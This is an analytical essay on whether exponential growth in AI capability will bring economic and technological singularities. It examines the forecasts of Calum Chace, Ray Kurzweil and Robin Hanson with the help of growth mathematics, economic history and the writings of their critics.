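# Exponential growth in AI capability and the claim that it leads to successive singularities

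## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a singularity is a point at which machines have become so capable that the normal rules of social and economic life stop working. Most authors who use the word mean a single event, but the writer Calum Chace expects two, an idea he sets out in his book *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018).

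According to the publisher's summary of Chace's book, exponential growth in AI capability is likely to bring about both an economic singularity and a technological singularity this century. At the economic singularity, machines become skilled enough to make many people unemployable and force an overhaul of economic and social systems. At the technological singularity, machines match and then surpass the cognitive abilities of an adult human, making humans the second-smartest species on the planet. Chace calls both events singularities because conditions become so extreme that "the normal rules break down". He thinks people can meet the challenge and that the rewards for doing so could be enormous.

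The condition "many people" is loose. In its strict form, the economic singularity is the moment when machines can do every paid task better, faster and more cheaply than people. A world in which machines had taken half of all jobs might meet the loose condition but would fall well short of the strict one.

### The claim in four steps

Chace's forecast is really a chain of four statements:

1. The capability of AI has grown exponentially, that is, by a roughly constant percentage each year.
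2. It will go on growing that way for decades.
3. The growth will carry AI past human thresholds: the skill and cost of a paid worker, and the general intelligence of an adult.
4. Past each threshold, the ordinary rules will fail.

Someone can accept any one of these statements and reject the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which covers only the technological singularity, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) stresses that it is much easier to show that a quantity is growing fast now than to show that it will keep that pace through many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He also asks which quantity is supposed to grow. Capability, unlike computing power, has no natural unit, so the first statement may be true on one measure of capability and false on another.

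Exponential growth is also neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to cross a threshold. Suppose a machine is at 1 per cent of the human level. If its capability doubles every two years, it reaches the human level in a little over 13 years. If it gains one percentage point a year, it takes 99 years. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, calls the slower case a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady pace until it overtakes it. But a machine whose capability grows exponentially for fifty years and then levels off just below the human level never crosses it. The shape of the growth curve therefore mostly affects when AI passes a threshold, since whether it does depends on the level at which growth stops.

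A growth curve cannot settle whether the economic order breaks down once machines become cheaper than workers. That breakdown is a prediction about wages, ownership and politics, and it has to be argued for separately from the claim about what machines cost.

### Exponential growth and how to recognise it

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that grows this way always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

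Exponential growth is dramatic within a working life only if the doubling time is short. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts added, and an exponential curve bends upwards ever more steeply. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Each doubling then lifts the curve by the same height, and each doubling takes the same time, so the curve becomes a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity starts at X₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years

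X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/T), and therefore log₂ X(t) = log₂ X₀ + t/T,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A line that bends upwards on such a chart means that the percentage rate is rising. One that bends over means that it is falling.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, uses a parable to illustrate the danger of missing exponential growth. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), lily pads on a lake double every few days. While they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, the owner sees no cause for worry and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they have covered the lake and killed his fish. Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve", and says the trend turns explosive shortly afterwards.

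The knee of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn sharply upward, depends on how the chart is drawn. Extending the chart by ten doublings and rescaling it to fit the page flattens the stretch that looked explosive and puts a new knee near the new right-hand edge. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection on The Technium, his online book in progress, arguing that whenever one looks at an exponential, the moment at which it seems to shoot up to infinity will be "just about now". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but rested his case on its consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million nodes, also in three doublings,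 and affected ordinary life far more. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, so if the later one mattered more, it was because of what people could do with a network of that size. A singularity in AI must likewise come from a threshold in the world, because an exponential has no special point of its own.

Two other kinds of growth look much like exponential growth for a while. An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, begins almost exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

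World population has shown traits of both. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and Thorstad recounts that exponential or even super-exponential curves fitted it well for much of that time. In a well-known 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, the population reached infinity by 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100. No one could have told from the early part of the curve alone which course it would take.

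### How the word "singularity" entered the subject

The term "singularity" came from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or an equation stops giving an answer. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least to his friend Stanislaw Ulam's memory of him. In *John von Neumann*, a posthumous account of von Neumann's life and work, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not put any of it in quotation marks, but Kurzweil and others later printed the sentence as von Neumann's own.

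Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to machine intelligence. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his short article in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote in the article that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was thinking partly of his own trade, because he argued that novelists could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future when they could not imagine what stood in between.

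Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the argument at a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of a superhuman mind, without which there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, finally fulfilling the old predictions of true technological unemployment. Vinge treats this unemployment as a symptom of the singularity, while Chace treats it as a separate event.

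Kurzweil moved the emphasis back towards speed. *The Six Epochs* describes the singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to exponential growth across information technology as a whole, including AI. His version relies the most on steady growth and is the closest to Chace's.

### Three meanings that are easy to confuse

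By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature, the word had collected nine meanings. He notes that many writers, Vinge included, use several at once.

| Meaning | What happens | Whom Sandberg cites |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
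| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a mind smarter than any human | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
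| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it turns from speeding up to slowing down | Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Three of these matter most for Chace's claim. "Infinite progress" is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. A prediction horizon is a limit on what people today can foresee. A change of social rules, which is closest to Sandberg's phase transition, is a change in how people live, work and govern themselves, whether or not anyone predicted it.

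Exponential growth cannot produce a mathematical singularity, meaning an infinite value at a finite date. Every doubling takes the same time, so only a finite number of doublings can happen by any given date, and the quantity is still finite. To become infinite at a finite date, the quantity needs doubling times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, the times add up to four years, and the quantity passes every finite value within that period. Even a rising growth rate may not be enough. Kurzweil finds that some trends follow a "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and these also stay finite at every date.

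Kurzweil has never claimed that exponential growth becomes infinite. In a reply to the blogger Kevin Drum, reproduced in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he wrote that an exponential "does not reach a mathematical singularity but it does reach fantastic levels eventually". A year later he told Kelly that the right image was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer has trouble seeing further in. The fact that nothing real becomes infinite is therefore not an objection to Kurzweil or Chace. Sandberg complains that critics often dismiss the whole subject on that ground. He adds that even a model that does run to infinity may be useful until it breaks down, as theories of gravity are.

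The claim must then rest on a prediction horizon or on a change of social rules, and Chace has used both. *Two Singularities* (Chace, 2015) explained the technological singularity by an event horizon beyond which the future becomes unknowable, whereas the summary of the later book describes rules breaking down. The choice affects how many singularities there can be. If the first singularity were a strict horizon, nobody before it could forecast a second, but one set of social rules can replace another and later be replaced itself. A change of rules is also easier to check. One can record now that most adults live by selling their labour and see later whether that still holds, while a horizon shifts with the observer's knowledge. For the economic singularity, at least, the change of rules is the better reading. The technological singularity depends more on the horizon, because few people can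 say which rules would hold among minds greater than their own.

### Where the four positions part

Kurzweil and Chace think steady exponential growth is enough to take AI past the human thresholds. The economist Robin Hanson sees economic history as a few long periods of roughly constant growth separated by abrupt jumps, and thinks another jump may be coming. A third group, following the statistician I. J. Good, expects a singularity only from feedback, in which AI systems build better AI systems and growth becomes super-exponential. Sceptics such as Thorstad and the forecaster Theodore Modis expect diminishing returns and curves that level off. These writers disagree about how long AI's growth has been exponential and on what scale, how long it can last, whether the rules of economics would still apply if machines were cheaper than workers, and which of the two singularities would come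 first.

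## The case for two singularities: Kurzweil and Chace

Chace's forecast depends on machine capability growing for decades, and Kurzweil makes the fullest argument that it will. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people use their existing tools to make better ones. Engineers design new computers on existing computers, for example, and better computers help them produce the next ones sooner. A technology that becomes more useful also attracts more money and researchers. Kurzweil concludes that technical progress speeds up exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He extends the law to biology, arguing that the evolution of DNA made later evolution faster.

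### S-curves and their successors

Exponential growth usually reaches a limit, as when rabbits arrive in a new habitat and multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil accepts that every individual method follows an S-curve, levelling off as it nears its limits. He argues that a different method then takes over and starts its own S-curve, so the series as a whole keeps rising exponentially.

Kurzweil's main example is computing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth computing method on his chart. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before chips. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

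Kurzweil's law holds only if a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits. Four such transitions in a century are decent evidence about computing. They are weaker evidence about technology in general, because Kurzweil charts fields that kept growing, which would exclude any field where no successor arrived.

Kurzweil backs the argument with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

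V = aW and dW/dt = bV, and therefore dW/dt = abW.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so both W and V do. He then lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too. New knowledge now arrives in proportion to N times V, which gives

dW/dt = abN · W.

The growth rate, abN, now rises exponentially as well, and that makes the growth "double" exponential. (The final formula he prints is milder than his own equations. Its exponent reduces to a multiple of t², which means that the growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

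All of this depends on b staying constant, meaning that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, b falls and growth can drop below exponential.

Kurzweil's own figures suggest that growth in computing power has not kept accelerating. In 2001 he found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Growth was still very fast, but slower than he had expected.

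The evidence is weaker for the wider claim that all technical change accelerates. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plots the gaps between major events, from the two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He combines fifteen lists of such events, drawn from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the gaps shrink steadily in all of them. Modis, one of the sceptics, had condensed the lists into 28 milestones with the same result. But the people who compiled these lists all lived near the end of the period they cover, and knew far more about the last century than about the tenth. An author writing in 1900 would probably have found a similar cluster of events close to his own time, including the steamship, the telegraph and the telephone.

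### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

To link computing power to human-level AI, Kurzweil estimates how many calculations the brain performs per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) settles on 10¹⁶ and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020.

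Kurzweil knows that hardware is not enough, and he expected the software to come from copying the brain's methods. In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so he expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to combine the hardware and software, and predicted that by the end of the 2020s (his usual date is 2029) a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

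Kurzweil calculates that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, and so needed more hardware to match, his forecast date would slip by only nine years. A millionfold error would delay it by seventeen. The forecast has no similar margin for error on software, because understanding of the brain does not improve as fast as scans of it do. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on when advanced AI will arrive, points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress.

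AI then advanced by a route that did not require a model of the whole brain. Kurzweil himself credits new algorithms and very large data sets for systems that write essays and pass bar exams. His date of 2029 still looks possible, but part of his reasoning for it was wrong.

The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
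2. The world will by then be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is roughly the capacity of all living human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the third step because he thinks the second does not yet expand human intelligence deeply enough to count. AI Impacts finds this puzzling, since doubling the planet's thinking capacity every year already sounds like a profound disruption. A billionfold increase may be a sensible upper limit, by which something drastic must surely have happened, but nothing in the argument shows that it would happen at that point rather than earlier.

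The last step also requires very rapid hardware growth. AI Impacts puts output in the early 2030s at between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second, so reaching the mid-2040s level takes twenty to thirty doublings in about fifteen years, or one every six to nine months. At the sixteen-month doubling time implied by Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2023, it would take 27 to 40 years, which would push the singularity, as he defines it, to about 2060 or later.

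Like Chace, Kurzweil expects two major events, though he calls only one of them a singularity. He describes human-level AI as "just the precursor" and expects the singularity when such machines redesign themselves too quickly for unaided people to follow. Good made a similar feedback argument, but Kurzweil bases his date on the price of computing.

### What Kurzweil predicted for the economy

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that if technology accelerates and drives the economy, economic growth should accelerate too. He thought the Federal Reserve was limiting growth to 3.5 per cent a year to prevent inflation, and that the US economy could safely grow faster. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to double about every decade. Starting from 3.5 per cent, that means 7 per cent by 2011 and 14 per cent by 2021. He also said share prices should triple as soon as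 investors understood his argument.

Little of it happened. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a check of the record by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, finds that US growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the Covid recession. The recession that began about seven years after the essay was the deepest since the Great Depression, and unusually long. Kurzweil had mocked the official pension forecasts for assuming steady growth of 3.5 per cent for fifty years, which he considered absurdly low but which has so far been too high.

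According to FAI, later reprints of the essay leave out the key paragraph on growth, and Kurzweil seems to have made no numerical growth forecast since 2005. In his 2024 book, he admits there is a "productivity puzzle": output per hour has grown more slowly since the internet boom of the 1990s, when it should have sped up. He argues that the gains are real but the statistics don't capture them. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and counted for that much in the national accounts. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for a few hundred dollars. He estimates that social media companies earned about $36 billion in advertising revenue from American users, while the time those users chose to spend was worth over $1 trillion a year.

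The second figure supports Kurzweil's case less than it seems to. US output in 2019 was about $21 trillion, so adding an uncounted trillion would have made the economy about 5 per cent larger. Spread over fifteen years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, far too little to make the growth rate double every decade. FAI suggests the simpler explanation that people value each further tenfold improvement in computing less than the one before. It also notes an awkward consequence of Kurzweil's account. If the benefits of AI come mainly as free services, they will not appear in output or tax receipts, even if AI does everything he expects.

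Growth could still take off. FAI fitted a standard statistical model to US growth since late 2020 to see what would count as a break with the past. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall well outside the model's 99 per cent range, but a quarter at 5 per cent would not.

For two decades, computing became thousands of times cheaper while the American economy grew at about its usual pace. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected the economy to speed up along with the machines, but not for Chace, who expects very little to change until machines cross a threshold.

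### Chace's argument

Economists have long answered fears about automation by pointing out that two centuries of machinery have not left people permanently out of work. When a machine makes production cheaper, it creates wealth, which leads to more demand and then to new jobs. Chace (2025), in an article for Forbes, accepts most of this argument.

Machines did leave horses out of work. By Chace's figures, 22 million horses were pulling vehicles in the United States in 1915, and today the country has two million horses of any kind. A horse had only its muscles to offer, so once engines were cheaper, it had no other job to move to. Because people also had minds, they moved into work that needed thought, speech or judgement when machines took over the heavy work.

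Chace thinks AI removes the option for displaced workers to move into other kinds of work. Most earlier automation was mechanisation, which replaced muscle, whereas AI replaces cognition. Chace lists driving, warehouse work, serving food, translation and writing simple marketing copy as jobs that machines already do without people in some settings.

Economists' second reply is to point to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by machines leaves less for people. Demand expands and new jobs appear. Chace agrees that new jobs will appear, but argues that "there is no reason why the new jobs must be done by humans". If a machine can learn a new job sooner and do it more cheaply than a person can, that job won't help people who are looking for work.

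Chace argues that because machines are improving very fast and people hardly at all, machines must eventually do everything that people do for money "cheaper, better, and faster". He sees two ways this could be avoided. People might stop improving the machines, but he rules this out because the incentives to continue are too strong. Or machines might reach a "silicon ceiling", a level beyond which they cannot improve.

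He says little about where such a ceiling might be. If it were just below human ability in even a few common kinds of work, people could keep selling their labor indefinitely. Cost matters as much as skill, since a robot that nurses patients perfectly will not replace a nurse if it costs more.

The horse example supports only part of this. It shows that a class of workers can permanently lose its work when machines can supply everything it offers more cheaply. But horses owned nothing, bought nothing and had no vote, and their owners could breed fewer of them. People without wages would still be citizens, and some of them would own the machines.

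Chace thinks those differences justify calling the event a singularity, since people would need another source of income. In 2015 he doubted that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be enough. He feared that most people would live on state handouts while a small minority owned the wealth and carried out all economic activity. He thought that minority would be tempted to separate itself from everyone else, even physically and mentally. Ten years later he was more hopeful. With labour and energy costs close to zero, he wrote, goods might become so cheap that the owners of the machines could support everyone else without an unbearable tax burden.

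### The avalanche

Chace thinks nearly everyone will stay employed until machines can do every paid task. Before that point, demand will grow for the tasks that only people can do, and people who lose other jobs will move into them, though they will have to change jobs more and more often. Once machines learn the last of these tasks, the economy will pass from full employment to full unemployment much faster than anyone expects, which Chace calls an avalanche. Most people who worry about automation instead picture it spreading from one profession to the next, with unemployment climbing over several years. Chace thinks this view repeats the lump of labour fallacy.

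Suppose, for example, that an economy has a hundred kinds of task and machines take over five of them each year. After nineteen years machines do 95 of the tasks, but everyone still has a job because they have all moved into the remaining five. A year later machines do those too, and no one works. Automation advances at a steady pace throughout, yet no one could have predicted the sudden loss of work from the employment figures.

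The example also shows that an avalanche requires three conditions. The last few kinds of work must be able to absorb everyone at a wage they can live on, which is a question for economic models. Workers must be able to retrain as quickly as machines displace them. And machines must master the last tasks at nearly the same time. If machines mastered office work in 2035, plumbing in 2045 and childcare in 2060, the result would look much more like the gradual decline that Chace rejects.

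He has a reason to expect AI to take over the last tasks together. By mid-2026 he was arguing that most of the remaining jobs are protected only because AI systems lack common sense, meaning an understanding of the situation in which they are working. A model that acquired it could take over many jobs at once. In a scenario he has imagined for 2033, several companies release such models within days of each other. Firms that adopt them cut their costs so far that competitors must follow or go bankrupt, and within months AI has taken over most jobs in the developed world.

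The argument is weaker for work that people keep for reasons that better common sense in machines would not remove, such as a legal requirement for a human signature, a customer's preference for a human carer or a shortage of robots. Chace himself says that human inertia holds automation back until the economic singularity arrives. His scenario relies on competition to overcome that inertia within months, which may be realistic for a software company but is harder to believe of a hospital or a school. Tractors and lorries replaced horses over several decades, not all at once.

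### How Chace's view has moved

Chace's date for the economic singularity has hardly changed in ten years, unlike some technological forecasts, which always stay the same number of years away. In September 2015 he expected it within three decades, or by 2045, and said that AI was not yet taking jobs, or not many. In 2025 he called 2040 a very reasonable possibility and thought that the heads of the leading AI companies, who had suggested this decade, were predicting it too soon. By mid-2026 he was a little more open to their view, but acknowledged that they had been over-optimistic before and that the 2030s might be a better estimate.

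His forecast has changed more. In *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) predicted that most people would become unemployable within a few decades, though he admitted that "we just don't know yet". He also doubted that economies invent many new kinds of work, writing that four fifths of the job categories in the US statistics had existed in 1900 and that nine tenths of American workers were in jobs that existed then. By 2025 he accepted that new jobs would appear but expected machines to take them. This position is stronger because it can be true even if the economists are right about job creation.

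The avalanche is also a change from the 2016 book. In a passage Hanson quotes, the book describes more and more people losing their jobs until falling demand shrinks the whole economy. That process is gradual and, unlike the 2025 version, would show up in the unemployment figures long before the end.

Chace has also strengthened his claim about the rate of growth. In 2016 he wrote that machines were improving "at an exponential rate, if not faster". In 2025 he called the rate "faster-than-exponential", because better algorithms compound the gains from Moore's law. This is a mistake, because two exponential trends multiplied together still give exponential growth. If hardware doubles in power every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year, their combined effect doubles every eight months, and that doubling time stays constant.

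In 2015 Chace expected the economic singularity to come "well before" the technological one, but by 2025 he expected only a few years between them.

The labour market has changed little over this period. In mid-2026 Chace acknowledged that the world's largest economies were close to full employment, and that AI was making some workers much more productive without yet taking over whole jobs on any scale. So little unemployment after ten years of rapid AI progress counts slightly against his 2016 account, but it is what he would expect under the avalanche argument.

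### Hanson's objection and the missing data

In his review of Chace's 2016 book, Hanson mainly criticized its evidence. Chace's chief reason for thinking that this time would be different was that there had been impressive demonstrations in areas such as image recognition. Hanson pointed out that people had given the same reason in every earlier automation scare. If impressive demonstrations preceded those false alarms too, new ones do little to show that this alarm is real.

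Chace had offered three premises: that machines can in principle do the tasks that make up our jobs, that they are approaching or overtaking human skill with images and language, and that they are improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all three could have been true for centuries and could stay true for centuries more. He argued that exponential progress in technology is compatible with a roughly constant rate of job loss. This would happen, for example, if some jobs need a thousand times more computing power than others, and some a billion times more. Each doubling of power would then let machines do only a few more jobs, about as many as the previous doubling added.

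Chace's book cited a prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, made in May 2015, that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100 that they would not have full human-level common sense by then. Ten years later, Chace himself thought they still lacked it. The rest of his forecast, that machines would outdo people at recognising images and get much better at understanding and answering speech, had held up better.

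Hanson also disputed the claim that mass unemployment would wreck the economy. He wrote that markets can do well as long as average demand keeps growing, even if the typical person's spending falls.

Replying to economists in general, Chace has since agreed that no data support the idea of technological unemployment. He says this is because the transition has not begun, just as there were no data on international air travel in 1908.

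This defence is sound, because if the avalanche argument is right, employment will stay high until shortly before the end, and high employment today is no evidence against it. But Chace can't use employment figures to support his thesis either. Someone who thinks people will always find new work also predicts full employment in 2026 and 2030, and the figures won't show which of them is right until it is too late to prepare. His thesis therefore needs another test, one that could show he was wrong well before the predicted avalanche.

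Chace's own argument suggests two measures. The first is how often people change jobs, which should rise as the human-only tasks run out. A flat or falling rate would count against him, but a rising rate would be weaker evidence in his favour, since ordinary automation also moves people between jobs. The second measure, whether new work goes to people or machines, would be more telling. If Chace is right, employers should increasingly give newly created tasks to machines from the start, even while total employment stays high. Hanson has proposed betting markets on when particular jobs will be automated, and Chace welcomed the idea in his 2016 book. Ten years later he still listed the search for a useful measure among his open questions.

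The comparison with flying suggests another measure. In 1908 no one had figures for international air travel, but anyone could look up how long an aeroplane had stayed in the air. That record rose from 59 seconds in 1903 to more than two hours by the end of 1908. The equivalent for AI would be the longest piece of paid work a machine can finish without help.

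## The case from economic history: Hanson's growth modes

Kurzweil and Chace both put their singularities in the future, but Hanson thinks the world has already been through at least two, the coming of farming and of industry. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, with uneven and very rapid change afterwards. The trend he means is the growth rate of the world economy.

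Hanson calls each long period of steady doubling a growth mode, and a singularity is the jump from one mode to the next. On this account, steady exponential growth happens between singularities, which almost reverses Chace's claim that it leads to them.

### Two jumps in the growth rate

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
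| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

The figure for hunters comes from population, because people living close to subsistence produce little more than they need to stay alive. Over roughly two million years, about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans, which is between eight and nine doublings. Farming communities then began to double every 900 years or so, and soon made up most of the world's population.

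The shifts to farming and to industry each took less time than the previous economy needed to double. The shift to farming took a few thousand years, while the hunting economy had taken 250,000 years to double. The shift to industry took a few centuries.

Most inventions, even famous ones, cause no such jump. Hanson points out that fire, writing, computers and plastics all arrived within a growth mode and did not change its basic growth rate. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he found no technology that had much visible effect on the figures. He also suggests, much more tentatively, two eras before hunting: one in which animal brains grew and one in which the universe grew. If those eras count, the next singularity would be the fifth rather than the third.

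### How Hanson fitted the modes

The statistical work behind the article comes from an older paper by Hanson, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson took a series of world output figures by the economic historian Bradford De Long and replaced the oldest ones with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

Hanson first modelled the series as a sum of exponentials. Every mode is present from the start, but the fast ones begin too small to have a visible effect until they overtake the slower ones. Four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. One of them, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no obvious way of life. He thought it appeared only because the Industrial Revolution had been too gradual for a simple sum to reproduce.

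Hanson's preferred model therefore has only three modes but lets each transition be sharp or gradual. The transition from hunting to farming was sharp, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was slow because the two helped each other. The average error fell slightly, to 1.7 per cent, and the doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

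The last of these doubling times is much shorter than the 15 years the economy was actually taking to double. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of the transition, and that the industrial part of the economy would not overtake the older part until 2020. At that crossover, growth in his model is the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year, which doubles output every twelve or thirteen years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, reports that world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Growth was well below what Hanson's preferred model required, at a time when it should have been speeding up.

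Hanson's own test had already shown a weakness there. He refitted both models to data only up to 1900 and used them to predict how much the economy would grow over the next century. It actually grew 37-fold. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth, but the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the crossover forty years later. He concluded that such models predict growth rates more reliably than dates.

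### From fifteen years to a few weeks

If the next jump is like the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the economy, which was doubling every 15 years or so, would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

His numbers don't quite give that range. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Dividing the 6.3 years of his preferred model by the same factors gives nine to 38 days, which is close to what he printed, so the article probably mixes the two models. The forecast is about as strange either way, but the discrepancy shows how much it depends on the choice of model. The four-exponential version, which has two smaller recent jumps, allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

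Hanson estimated that if such a transition were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from normal growth. Within two more years it might have grown a millionfold.

Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so by this comparison the next jump was already overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the jump would come around 2075.

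Hanson's estimate of when the next growth mode might begin has depended heavily on his method. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he suggested a faster mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay dated the same month, he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment and put the change about 150 years away. A reader quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because most people who had heard it would be dead if growth took off in 2130.

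### Why he expects machine intelligence to cause it

Hanson identifies machine intelligence as the likely source of the next jump in growth mostly by elimination. A huge improvement in one small sector cannot speed up a whole economy, because returns diminish as other sectors fail to keep up. Even radical nanotechnology, he argues, would mainly reduce the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of US output. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the remainder is an indirect return on labour. Only something that replaced human work, or greatly improved it, would have a large enough effect.

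Hanson expects growth to jump for three reasons. Factories can make a machine worker far sooner than parents and schools can raise a human one, and this difference alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a workforce made of computers would fall just as fast. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them.

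Hanson's argument requires only machines that can do most important mental tasks about as well as humans. They don't have to be cleverer than people, and AI doesn't have to improve at any particular rate, so his argument is less demanding than Kurzweil's or Good's.

The argument must still explain why the change would be sudden, since machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without an explosion. Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, where the tasks people do best are on high ground and a rising sea covers those that machines do better. If the landscape includes a wide plateau, a small rise in the sea would flood a vast number of tasks at once. Chace's avalanche depends on a very similar condition.

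Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the most likely route to human-level machines was whole brain emulation, a computer model copied neuron by neuron from a scan of one person's brain. Such a copy should be roughly as good as a person at nearly everything. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) doubted that anyone could build one, because a brain depends on the physical experience of the body it grew up in. A reader replied that a machine able to learn to use a body in a year or two would be impressive enough.

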